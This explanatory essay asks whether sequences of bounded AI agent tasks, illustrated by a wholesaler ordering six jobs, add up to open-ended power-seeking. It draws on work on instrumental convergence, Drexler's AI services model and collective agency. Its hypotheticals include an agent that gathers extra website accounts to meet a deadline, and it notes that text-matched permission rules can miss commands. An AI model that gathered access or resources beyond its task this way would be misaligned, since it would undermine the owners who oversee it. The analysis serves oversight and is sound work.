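# Whether sequences of bounded AI tasks add up to open-ended power-seeking by human-AI systems

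## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a program that works towards an assigned result by taking actions such as running code, browsing the web, editing files and sending messages. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model. AI safety researchers have worried for almost two decades that a capable enough agent would seek power. They reason that money, access and continued operation help with nearly any large goal, so an agent with such a goal has a reason to pursue them.

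An agent with a small job has much less reason to seek power. If it has one day and $200 to compile a list of prices, having more money next year won't help it make the list. But the person who ordered the list may well have a use for that money, and may order another job tomorrow and more after that. The question is whether a series of small, limited jobs, each harmless enough on its own, can add up to an open-ended pursuit of power by the people and the agents together.

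### Six tasks for a wholesaler

Take the owner of a regional wholesaler who wants the firm to become the largest in its region and to stay the largest. The owner gives AI agents six tasks, each with one day and $200:

1. Map rivals' prices.
2. Renegotiate the firm's supplier contracts.
3. Draft a loan application.
4. Write software that reprices the firm's goods.
5. List the rivals that are in debt.
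6. Prepare purchase offers for some of those rivals.

All of it costs $1,200 and takes six days if the agents work one after another. Firms have long paid consultants and accountants to do the same things, and nothing on the list looks alarming.

Each job is a *bounded task*, meaning it has a defined output, an end time, a budget and a limited set of permitted effects. The permitted effects probably need the most care in practice, because an agent can stay well within a one-day deadline and a $200 budget and still commit the firm to a three-year contract with one email.

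The owner, by contrast, has an *open-ended goal*, meaning one that no finite result completes, so more resources always help. The firm becomes the largest once its sales pass those of its biggest rival, but the goal of staying the largest is never completed. However far ahead the firm gets, another warehouse or cheaper credit makes next year's lead a little safer.

The owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation the agents work for and whose aims the tasks serve. The agents needn't know those aims. The agent that lists rivals in debt is told to make a list, and it could do the job just as well for a charity that advises struggling firms.

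*Carry-over* links the six jobs. It is whatever a finished task leaves for later ones, such as money, contracts, access rights, software or stored notes. The repricing software uses the price map. Better supplier terms strengthen the loan application, the loan pays for the purchases, and the sixth agent uses the list of debtors to find whom to approach. The repricing software also keeps running after the agent that wrote it has finished. A *sequence* is a run of tasks for one principal in which later tasks can use what earlier ones left. The *human-AI system* consists of the principal, the agents and the carry-over.

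*Re-tasking* is choosing and issuing the next task when one ends. *Re-authorization* is a person's decision that the sequence may go on, and with what task, budget and permissions. The wholesaler's owner does both, probably at the same time, so the difference is easy to miss. In *automated re-tasking*, an AI chooses and issues the next task without a person's decision each time. For example, a planning program could pick and issue the wholesaler's fourth task overnight. Re-authorization can also be missing when a person does the re-tasking, since an owner can choose every task out of habit and never ask whether buying up rivals should continue.

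Finally, *power-seeking* means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from interference because they will be useful later. The term does not imply wrongdoing. A shopkeeper who saves up for a second shop seeks power in this sense, and so does the wholesaler's owner, who wants the loan for what it will buy.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals (the things an agent pursues for their own sake) make the same means useful, such as resources and continued existence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves, protecting their goals against change, protecting themselves, and acquiring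 resources and using them efficiently.

Omohundro's stock example is a chess robot. A robot plays no chess while it is switched off, so one that picks whatever actions lead to the most chess will pick actions that keep it running. The argument assumes little about the system. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation of the paper, he defines an intelligent system as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and says he doesn't care what the goal is or how engineers built the system. Some goals are exceptions, such as turning oneself off, but he regards them as irrelevant to most real systems.

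Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later restated the drives as short conditionals about chess and added that they apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. That addition matters most for the wholesaler, because the owner's goal fits the same conditionals. If the goal is to stay the largest wholesaler, the owner should avoid bankruptcy, because a bankrupt firm would not be the largest. If more warehouses help the firm stay the largest, the owner should try to get them.

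In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis the form that most later writers discuss. He wrote that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent means for people in modern societies because it keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody has a drive to do it.

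Bostrom discusses five convergent means. The table sets his reason for each beside what it could look like at the wholesaler.

| Convergent means | Why it helps with many goals | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that is still around can go on working for its goal | Enough cash to survive a price war |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | An agent that still has the goal later will still act on it | A shareholders' agreement that binds the owner's heirs to the aim |
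| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | The price map, the list of rivals in debt |
| Technological perfection | Better methods turn the same inputs into more output | The repricing software |
| Resource acquisition | Resources can serve almost any goal | Cheaper supplies, the loan, the rivals themselves |

All six tasks fit the table's categories, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the categories are broad enough to include nearly any useful business task. A firm that only wanted to survive until its owner retired might also order the first four tasks.

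Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that people tend to omit when they repeat it, and several of these qualifications apply to firms. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. New technology takes money to buy and effort to learn. An agent that cannot acquire resources cheaply, or that competes with others of similar strength, may not find further expansion worthwhile. The wholesaler is in this position, because its rivals fight back and its bank charges interest. So the thesis gives the owner a reason to gain power but doesn't settle how much power is worth gaining.

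Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also assumes an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". The owner's goal does so without limit, whereas the agent that maps prices needs to last only until the evening. But even a goal that sounds small can lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again, test them again, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, as long as the extra resources had no downside for it and no other action looked better to it. A deadline and a budget add such a downside.

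One critic of the thesis is Thorstad (2026), whose *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Thorstad doubts that the arguments so far establish the second claim in the strong form that predictions of catastrophe require.

### What a single yes can cover

People can authorize an agent's work at four levels, and the levels differ in how much happens between one human decision and the next.

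At the narrowest level, a person approves *each action*. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 let the user approve or reject individual operations while the agent works. One programming task, such as reorganising the code that logs users in, can set off dozens of approval prompts. If each of the wholesaler's six tasks set off that many, the owner would face well over a hundred decisions in six days. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, has a milder version, in which the agent can read, reason and prepare without asking and needs explicit approval only for consequential external actions.

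A person can also approve *a plan*, in which the agent sets out its steps beforehand and one approval covers them all. For the supplier contracts, the plan would name the suppliers, the discount to ask for and what the firm will offer in return. The owner then knows how the negotiation is meant to go, but has not decided what to do if a supplier makes an unexpected counter-offer.

When an owner approves *a whole task*, they fix the output, deadline, budget and permitted effects, and leave the method to the agent. Some recent software designs are built around such tasks. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) gives every task an identity, an ownership record and a lease that expires, and particular actions within the task can still wait for a human decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly recommends that access to sensitive systems last only as long as the task, but it allows standing permissions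 for routine work that is easy to undo.

The widest level is *a standing mandate*, a rule that covers many tasks in advance. The owner might write, "Until the end of June, run any pricing or purchasing task under $200 a day, and ask before signing anything." *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a technical form for such a rule: a statement, digitally signed by the approver, that specifies which actions are permitted, which need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate to other agents, and when the statement expires. The idea is much older than AI, and *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules rather than every action. It proposes that an agent act freely inside the rule, ask at its boundary, and escalate or abstain beyond it.

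So the same six days of work could take the owner more than a hundred decisions, or six (one per plan or per task), or one.

Published scales of agent autonomy address some of the same issues. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks systems by the user's role, from an operator who plans the work and invokes the agent to an observer who has activity logs and an emergency off switch. The lowest level in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) covers agents that run bounded tasks only when a person explicitly invokes them, and the fourth covers agents that run open-ended workflows towards human-defined goals within fixed constraints. The wholesaler is hard to place on such a scale. Judged task by task, the arrangement belongs at the lowest level, because all six jobs were bounded and a person started each one. Over the whole week, though, the arrangement pursues an open-ended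 goal through many linked steps, which is close to the fourth level, except that the owner links the steps.

Re-authorization needs its own name because an owner can approve every action, plan and task without deciding whether the sequence should continue. If a standing mandate has an expiry date, somebody has to make that decision when the date arrives, unless the mandate renews automatically.

### Where the question comes from

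In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could arrive as a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own plans. In a summary with the same title, the AI researcher Rohin Shah describes a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time, which is most of the definition of a bounded task. Drexler took up Bostrom's condition on time, that final goals must "concern the future" (*Superintelligence*, 2014), and concluded that convergent means would only hinder such services. He added that it would be natural for these means to be "hotly pursued by human organizations (or AI agents)" that employ the services.

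The report explains at length why the services are safe to use but says much less about the organisations that use them, though it warns that unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations could create enormous risks. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, objected to this balance in a comment under Shah's summary. Dai thought the report had reduced the human side to what people might choose to do with their capabilities, and preferred to ask how to design human-AI systems that minimise total risk. Shah was more hopeful because people could build further services to anticipate such problems, such as one that judges how disruptive a new technology will be. Dai replied that the services most important for safety might arrive only after people already had the more basic ones. They did not settle the disagreement, but assessing a particular firm and its agents may not require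 a general answer, because most of what matters can be inspected.

Someone who has to judge an arrangement like the wholesaler's can ask, in this order:

1. What do the limits on each task cover, and what does the task leave behind? If nothing carries over, six errands stay six errands.
2. Do the owner and the agents act as one agent, or does the work pull in several directions?
3. Does the goal behind the sequence reward gaining power? "Stay the largest" probably does, and "replace the delivery van" does not.
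4. How much does human approval slow the sequence down?
5. How well do people check what they approve?
6. Does a person or an AI choose the next task?
7. What would limit the sequence as a whole, as opposed to each day's work?

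## Check what each task's limits cover and what it leaves behind

The agent that maps rivals' prices has no use for next year's money, because its work ends tonight. Drexler built a general argument on this observation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can apply almost any level of intelligence to almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, and it implies that a very capable system can do a very small job.
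2. Convergent means such as resources and self-preservation help with a wide range of goals, but not with all of them. They help with goals of indefinite scope and duration.
3. In a task with a narrow scope and a short duration, these means don't pay for themselves. An agent that stopped to gather them would waste resources.
4. Practical tasks are narrow and short, or people can make them so, because somebody is paying for the result and wants it soon.
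5. Systems that each do bounded tasks could therefore provide nearly every service people want from advanced AI, and none of them would have a reason to gather power.

Drexler's example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives. More intelligence would improve the translation without broadening its goal. He thinks people can just as easily set limits on the work around a task, such as asking users what they want, setting up systems and monitoring quality.

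The claim that practical tasks are bounded, or can be, is probably the weakest part of the argument. It mostly concerns how people could set tasks, and the wholesaler's owner could just as easily give an open-ended instruction like "get us better terms from our suppliers" and leave the AI to it. Translation has built-in limits because the source text is finite and the result is only text. Four of the wholesaler's six tasks also end in a document. The other two, the contract negotiation and the repricing software, act on the world directly, so the owner has to write their limits.

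### Small goals that reward large means

Drexler himself reports an example of a narrow goal that sets no limit on resources, from a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. Playing the best possible game of chess covers only one game, but turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery would serve that goal, because "best possible" sets no upper limit on quality. "Get the lowest possible price from each supplier" has the same flaw, which "Get at least 3% off, or report that you couldn't" avoids.

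*Satisficing* means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, lists incentives to satisfice among the softer ways to bound an agent, alongside hard limits such as a fixed computing budget or a ban on outside communication. Bostrom describes an agent that makes its 32 paperclips and then keeps checking them, so a modest target probably needs a hard limit as well.

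A second complication is an exception in Shah's summary of Drexler, which says a bounded service won't have the usual convergent subgoals unless they help with the task before the service reaches its bound. That exception can be large. Suppose rivals' websites list 10,000 prices and let each account look up 100 an hour. With one account, the price-mapping agent needs 100 hours but has only 24. If it spends an hour opening 20 accounts, it can finish in six hours. Gathering extra access helps whenever it saves more time than it takes, and here it is the only way to meet the deadline. With a two-hour deadline, the accounts would be useless because the job would fail either way.

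So Drexler's argument holds for power that would be useful only after the deadline, but it is much weaker for power that is useful before then. The 20 accounts also still exist the next morning, when the agent has no further use for them but the owner might.

### Which of the four limits is missing

If an owner sets three of a bounded task's four limits carefully, the task can still escape through the fourth:

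| Missing limit | What the owner did limit | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "Work out how to make us the largest": one day, $200, may only write files in one folder | The agent writes a plan to buy out every rival over five years |
| Time | Repricing software: $200 to write and run it, may change only the firm's own prices | The program is still changing prices years later |
| Budget | A table of rivals' prices by tonight, may look up and buy data | The agent buys every market report on sale |
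| Permitted effects | New terms from three suppliers by tonight, for $200 | The agent signs long contracts in the firm's name |

The contract in the last row costs the most. It commits the firm to buying $10,000 of goods a month for three years, or $360,000 in total. That is 1,800 times the task's budget, yet the agent may have spent only a few dollars to sign it. A budget usually covers only what the agent spends, so someone has to set a separate limit on what the agent may promise.

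The missing output limit is easier to overlook, because a file in a folder looks harmless. In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined someone asking a bounded planning service for a plan to cure cancer, and assumed that the builder had removed whatever made the service's plans suitable for human review. Dai saw nothing in the service's limits that would keep the plan from including human extinction or the deception of anyone who might object. Shah conceded that the convergent subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the service. Shah still expected this to be easier to fix, partly because people could ask for a pragmatic reading of the request, but admitted to having trouble saying why. When one of the wholesaler's tasks produces a plan, the owner should check the plan's limits too, since the task's deadline and budget won't apply to whoever carries out the plan.

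It also matters whether anything enforces a limit. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, written instructions influence what the model tries to do, while permission rules block actions whatever the model decides. But these rules can miss commands because they match the command's text. In Anthropic's own example, a rule against "git push", which uploads code changes, doesn't catch the same command with an extra option in the middle. For firmer limits on files and network access, the company recommends isolating the agent from the rest of the computer.

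Permissions can also grow while a task runs. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 programming agents, found that OpenAI's Codex CLI gives the model a tool for requesting wider access during a session. Someone who checks permissions only at the start of a task could therefore miss access granted later.

### Why bounded tasks can add up to something unbounded

Even if all six of the wholesaler's tasks pass these checks, together they may not be bounded. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan has pointed out that bounded parts can make up an unbounded whole. Each researcher's job has limited resources and limited effects, but research in general has no such limits. The same is true of one person's job and the economy.

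Some limits on individual tasks also limit the whole sequence. If no task costs more than $200, six tasks cost at most $1,200, and total spending is capped as long as somebody limits the number of tasks. But this doesn't cap what the firm can do with the results, because it can combine them.

Two formal papers from 2026 prove related claims about safety. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a small example in which two agents that each cannot reach a forbidden capability can reach it together. The example needs only three capabilities and one rule, under which two of the capabilities together give access to the third. The wholesaler has a case with the same structure. The firm can't buy anyone with only a list of rivals in debt, or with only a loan and no target, but with both it can buy a struggling rival cheaply. Someone who asks only what each item leads to by itself will miss the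 combination.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) goes further and shows that any list of approved agents either lets through an unsafe pair or rejects a safe one. In its model, a system is unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. The proof constructs two families of agents, locks and keys. Each agent is safe alone, and a lock and a key are unsafe together only if their numbers match. Every lock and every key has some harmless partner, so a list that admits every safe pair must include them all, which means it also admits the matching pairs.

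Both proofs concern forbidden capabilities or programs, so they apply to the wholesaler only by analogy. They show that bad combinations exist, but not how common they are. The proofs and Filan's point show that bounded parts don't guarantee a bounded whole, but they don't show that the whole is unbounded. Lock 3 and key 5 are harmless together, and so are most errands that people run in the same week. Research and the economy grow without limit because people keep adding tasks that use the results of earlier ones.

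The combination can be checked directly. In the *Pandora's Toolbox* model, running a system for a finite number of steps is enough to determine whether it is safe, but the number of steps used in the proof grows exponentially with the number of agents. Hyland and colleagues, who recommend building large systems out of bounded agents, see the coordinator as a weak spot. They write that if coordination takes a general, highly capable agent with unrestricted access to information and tools, the design has brought back the single powerful system "at a higher level". They suggest using several coordinators with narrow mandates that check each other. At the wholesaler, the coordinator is the owner, on whom nobody has set limits. Drexler also accepted that a whole economy of bounded services would tend towards convergent means, though he denied that this makes it an agent.

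### Keep a record of the carry-over

Since tasks add up through what they leave behind, the useful thing to inspect is the carry-over. After each task, someone should write down what the firm gained, who holds it, when it expires and which later task needs it. For the wholesaler, with the 20 accounts and the three-year contracts included, the record might look like this:

| Task | What the firm gained | Who holds it | When it expires | Later task that needs it |
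|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price map | A table of prices; 20 accounts on rivals' websites | Shared folder; saved logins | The prices go stale in weeks, the accounts never expire | 4 |
| 2. Supplier contracts | Lower costs; a duty to keep buying | The firm | In three years | 3 |
| 3. Loan application | A file on the firm's finances; the loan, if the bank agrees | The owner | When the loan falls due | 6 |
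| 4. Repricing software | A program that can change prices in the web shop | The firm's server | Never | None on the list |
| 5. Rivals in debt | Names and amounts | Shared folder | Goes stale in months | 6 |
| 6. Purchase offers | Draft offers; the rivals, if they sell | The owner | The offers lapse, the purchases don't | None yet |

The last column helps someone who wants to intervene. If the owner's accountant wanted to stop the firm from buying rivals without disturbing anything else, the loan would be the thing to block, because only the purchases depend on it.

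Items that never expire are worth reviewing, especially when no planned task needs them. Once the price map exists, the firm no longer needs its accounts on rivals' websites, but it can still use them next year, even if nobody decided to keep them. The repricing program is a harder case because the firm wants it to run. The owner could give it an end date and renew it after checking how it has affected prices.

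When it isn't obvious whether a task depends on carry-over, one can ask whether a contractor new to the firm could do it from the written brief alone. The contractor could compile the list of rivals in debt if the debts are in public records. The purchase offers depend on carry-over, because the contractor would need that list and the loan.

By contrast, suppose the owner orders six translations of product manuals in a week. Each agent receives a text and returns a text, and no translation depends on another. The last column of the record would be empty, and the firm would be no better placed to order another manual after the hundredth than after the first. Drexler describes a design that preserves this separation, in which people apply fixed copies of a system, without memory, to one problem after another, so that no copy has information about earlier problems. If the translator starts keeping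 a glossary, something does carry over, though a glossary of pump parts is unlikely to worry anyone. The record is for judging how much each task carries over, and most entries will be minor.

A bigger arrangement needs more columns. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes an eight-field record for each item an agent retains. The most useful fields for the wholesaler would be who authorized the item's use and which decisions it has influenced. If the price map turns out to be wrong, the owner can use the second field to find which prices to correct. The paper also requires that a deletion reach every copy and summary. Deleting the list of debtors does little if the purchase offers repeat it and an agent has saved notes on it.

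### What current agents keep between tasks

This check is much easier when an agent resets after each task. Ding and colleagues explain that a designer can then judge the agent one task at a time, by asking whether its current instructions are clean and its current actions authorized. That stops working once something from an earlier task can influence or authorize the next action.

Five of the 13 programming agents in *Inside the Scaffold* treat each task as independent, and four of those are mainly for benchmark tests. The five command-line agents meant for everyday work all keep something between sessions. Cline and Gemini CLI save rules that the model writes for itself, Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions, and OpenCode stores entire sessions, including messages and costs.

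AI systems carry things over between sessions mostly for convenience. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) addresses systems that discard everything at the end of a session, so returning users have to explain the data, tools and output format again. It proposes keeping the reusable parts, including the set-up for tools and sign-ins. People can want this without any interest in power, and carry-over will probably grow whether or not anyone is thinking about it.

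Companies differ on whether their agents keep notes between sessions by default. Each Claude Code session starts fresh, but the agent writes notes for itself about the user's preferences, corrections, ongoing work and deadlines, and reads an index of them at the start of the next session. Anthropic turns this on by default for sessions on the user's own computer. The notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them, but Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a user who looks back a year later may find the agent's conclusions without the conversations that led to them. OpenAI's Codex can also turn earlier work into stored notes, but users have to turn the feature on, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Memories*. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a guide for heavy users, recommends long-lived conversations in which context, preferences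 and old decisions accumulate.

Access rights persist too, though less obviously. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the approval for all later tasks in the same code repository (the project's shared store of files). The prompt for approving file edits looks much the same, but that approval ends with the session.

Personal agents go further because they keep their access between tasks. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, in September 2026. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company as saying that each has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to over 4,000 apps, and reads the connected apps in the background when the user isn't working with it. One tester's agent noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved. It could do so because its access to the tester's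 apps had not ended with the previous job. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in December that subscribers could now have one on the $20-a-month plan, which costs a tenth of the wholesaler's budget for a single task.

Tools for cleaning up are further behind. Ding and colleagues warn that an access token, a digital key to an outside service, can outlast the consent that justified it, and that researchers usually treat tokens as settings rather than as things with a lifespan. Of the 435 works in their survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling back its effects. Commercial products may do better than these counts of research papers and similar works suggest, but an owner probably shouldn't expect the software to clean up unasked.

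At the end of each task, someone at the wholesaler has to delete or date the notes, close the spare accounts and withdraw the logins. Restoring the agent to an earlier state isn't enough, because that doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. Ding and colleagues describe agents that, after such a restoration, send a slightly different version of a request they had already made. The receiving service treats it as new, so a payment can go out twice. The supplier who holds a signed three-year contract will also keep delivering, whatever the owner deletes.

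## Check whether the person and the agents act as one agent

A record of the carry-over lists what the wholesaler could use later, but power-seeking also requires someone who uses it to seek power. None of the six agents qualifies, because each one's work ends within a day. The owner does qualify, but didn't map the prices or negotiate the contracts, and may not have known how. So anyone judging the arrangement has to decide whether the owner and the agents together count as one agent that seeks power, or whether the owner is only a customer who bought six separate services.

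Philosophers have long disagreed about when a group is an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the philosopher Christian List's view that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. The wholesaler arguably has all three in its price map, its owner's aim and its agents. On a rival view, groups have intentions only "as if", by analogy with people or because, say, a court decides to treat them that way. An accountant judging the wholesaler doesn't need to settle this disagreement if treating the firm as though it had a goal predicts what it will do next.

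### A test that relies on prediction

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turned this idea into a formal test. Roughly, a group is a collective agent if one can predict its members' joint actions by assuming that the group rationally pursues a goal. The definitions build on one another:

- A *utility function*, U, gives a score to each way things could turn out.
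- The *context*, c, is everything outside the decision-maker's own policy: how the world works and which policies everyone else follows.
- A *rationality relation*, R, picks out, for each context, the policies that a decision-maker with utility U could rationally adopt. In the version the researchers mostly use, *best response*, R(c) contains the policies with the highest expected U in context c.
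- An *(R, U)-agent* is a decision-maker whose actual policy belongs to R(c) in every context c.
- A *non-trivial* agent also behaves differently in at least two contexts.

Without the last requirement, anything would count as an agent. A stone, for example, responds perfectly to a utility function that gives every outcome the same score. The claim that the owner wants whatever the owner orders has the same defect. It fits any list of tasks, so it can't predict which tasks the owner will order.

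The group comes in through a comparison of two models. Take a detailed model of the wholesaler, with the owner and the six agents as separate decision-makers, and a simple one with a single decision-maker called "the firm". The simple model is a *valid abstraction* of the detailed one if the two still agree after somebody changes something:

P(τ(V); y) = P′(V′; ω(y))

Here y is a change to the detailed model and V is what then happens in it. The function τ translates those events into the simple model's terms, ω translates the change, and V′ is what then happens in the simple model. The equation must hold for every change that ω covers, including no change at all. If it does, and "the firm" is a non-trivial agent in the simple model, one can treat the owner and the agents as one agent. A goal that fits only the firm's past behaviour isn't enough.

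The researchers also prove that a group can't pass if every part follows a fixed policy whatever the context. Such a group is at most a trivial agent, provided the simple model keeps all the information the policy uses. Suppose the repricing software always undercuts the cheapest rival by 1%. It reacts to rivals' prices, but it would keep undercutting them even if customers stopped caring about price. An owner who noticed this and rewrote the rule would be responding to a new context, so the owner and software together could pass.

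### Parts that don't share the goal of the whole

The main worked example is the *actor-critic* method, a standard way of training AI systems by reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is to predict accurately. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither maximizes the reward itself.

Suppose lever A pays out 30% of the time and lever B 70%. An accurate critic predicts payout rates of 0.3 and 0.7, so the actor pulls B. If the odds are swapped, the predictions swap and the actor pulls A. A single agent that wanted the payout would make the same choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single reward-maximizer is a valid abstraction of the actor and critic together. This abstraction also explains why the pair has a reason to influence the state of the world that determines the reward, even though analyzing each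 part alone finds no such reason.

The wholesaler has a similar pair. The first agent's job is to make an accurate price map, and the repricing software picks whichever price looks best on it. Together they can pursue more sales even if neither has "more sales" as its goal.

Parts that share a goal can also fail the test. Suppose two purchasing agents both want the largest discount for the firm. Supplier A gives a 1% discount and supplier B gives 2%, but only if both agents order from the same supplier. If both have started with A, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent placing both orders would always choose B. In the researchers' version of this example, the detailed model has two stable outcomes and the simple model has one, so the abstraction isn't valid. It becomes valid if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adjust. An owner can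 get the same result, with less reasoning, by telling both agents to use B. A principal can therefore make a set of well-meaning agents act more like one agent by coordinating them.

### Two changes to try on the wholesaler

The paper reports no experiments on firms or language-model agents, though the researchers suggest using the framework to look for goals that emerge in networks of such agents. A rough version of the check is possible without the formal model.

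One test is whether the tasks change when the owner's aim changes. Suppose the owner decides to retire next year and sell the firm. If the owner and the agents act as one, the tasks should no longer include listing rivals in debt, making purchase offers, or arranging supplier contracts that a buyer of the firm might not want. If the same tasks continue for months, they probably come from habit, a standing mandate or a planning program.

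One test is to swap one agent for another. Suppose a different company's model maps the prices. If the firm alone sets the direction, its next task should still be the supplier contracts. If the new agent's report leads the firm to a different task, some of the direction was coming from the agent. The two agents should be about equally skilled, because a much better one could change the plan by making new things possible.

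An owner is unlikely to retire for the sake of a test, so in practice one asks what would happen or looks for a change that has already occurred. A refusal from the bank would be informative. If the owner orders an application to a second bank the next morning, the goal "stay the largest" has some predictive value. It also helps to write down the supposed goal before predicting the next task. The first four tasks don't distinguish "stay the largest" from "last until the owner retires", but the list of rivals in debt does.

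Agency can also be *divided*, so that one party holds the aim, another draws up the plan, another chooses among plans and another carries out the chosen one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a software project with a planner agent, executor agents and a reviewer agent. The paper argues that these agents do not form a society because they have different functions but no objectives of their own, and it contrasts a real society with a "coordinated hive-mind".

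When several parts seek power together, it is easy to miss this by examining each part separately. Suppose a planning agent at the wholesaler suggests three rivals to buy, the owner picks one, and another agent writes to that company. The planner only answered a question, the writer only followed an instruction, and the owner only chose from a list. Yet the three together can pass both tests. If they fail the swap test because a different planner would have suggested a new delivery service instead of the three purchases, the owner had less choice than it seemed. This matters more when an AI also chooses from the list.

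### Drexler's objections, with an owner in charge

Drexler argued in 2019 that people treat many agents as one far too easily, and called the case for doing so "extraordinarily weak". Part of his complaint is that the usual conditions for rational choice only forbid an agent's choices from contradicting each other, and an agent that acts once can't contradict itself. So we can learn almost nothing about an agent's goals from its rationality on a one-day task. This fits the requirement that an agent be non-trivial, and is a good reason to examine sequences.

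He also points out that there is no standard way to combine agents' utilities. If one agent scores outcomes by cost and another by speed, no general formula determines how many dollars an hour is worth. This objection is much weaker when a single principal sets every task, because the principal decides what an hour is worth. It becomes stronger again if an agent starts pursuing its own goals or if several people share the role of principal.

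The objection that holds up best is that a client can deal with the agents separately, by talking to one of them or to its competitor, and a one-agent model omits that option. At the wholesaler, the accountant can question the agent that drafted the loan application, or ask another company's agent to criticise the purchase offers. The one-agent model may predict the sequence of tasks well and still leave out the points where an outsider could check it.

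Drexler adds that AI services can compete with or criticise one another, and that fixed functions can't negotiate a common purpose without the client's knowledge. That is a reason to doubt that the agents would conspire, but a weaker reason to treat them as separate from the owner. The owner could set two agents to negotiate with the same supplier and keep the better deal, so their competition would serve the owner's aim.

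He says people could deliberately build agents out of services, and that unintended ones "must be a real concern". But he claims that groups of services do not behave like an agent by default. A person who sets every task has already departed from that default.

### When several people set the tasks

Firms often have more than one principal, and in those firms Drexler's point about aggregation needs an answer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that an entity can set and achieve goals without a single mind or an all-powerful hierarchy. One of its examples is a group of mathematicians who set out in the 1930s to reformulate modern mathematics rigorously, under the shared pen name Nicolas Bourbaki. Such entities can contain smaller ones with their own goals. For example, a wholesaler's purchasing department might want low stocks while its sales staff want full shelves.

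Jørgensen and colleagues simulated a case in which the outcome depended on how people combined their wishes. The simulation had 1,000 citizens across five countries, and each country decided how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a model to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The baseline assumed that pollution would stay at its original level. The errors below are summed across the countries and averaged over 500 changes that the model had not seen in training.

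| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% better |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% better |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% worse |

The result for honest reporting is the least surprising, because the researchers knew beforehand that the one-agent model fits that system exactly. They had no such guarantee for median voting, so that result is more informative. The random dictator did badly even though one person decided for each country each time, probably because that person kept changing. These results come from a simulation with simple preferences, which the researchers present as a proof of concept.

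Suppose three partners own the wholesaler and want one, two and six new warehouses a year. If they take the median, the firm opens two, and an outsider can predict its behavior by treating it as a firm that wants two. It would still open two if the most ambitious partner came to want ten, but it would open six if the middle partner did. If the partners take turns setting the agents' tasks, the firm opens one, two or six depending on whose turn it is, and no single goal predicts its behavior well.

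### When nobody sets the direction

A market can move in a direction even though it has no owner to question. Drexler calls this *tropism*, the biological term for growth towards or away from a stimulus, as when a plant bends towards light. He thinks that in a world full of AI services, local incentives would produce a drift towards convergent means without anyone planning it. For instance, software that does useful work without disrupting its own operation stays in use, companies compete to improve technology, and resources go to services that provide value or steal. He writes that crediting such a system with a will would be like crediting an ecosystem or an economy with one, which may be a useful perspective but isn't an equivalence. He adds that the argument that the system would turn itself into an agent to gain power is circular, because only an agent would act for that reason.

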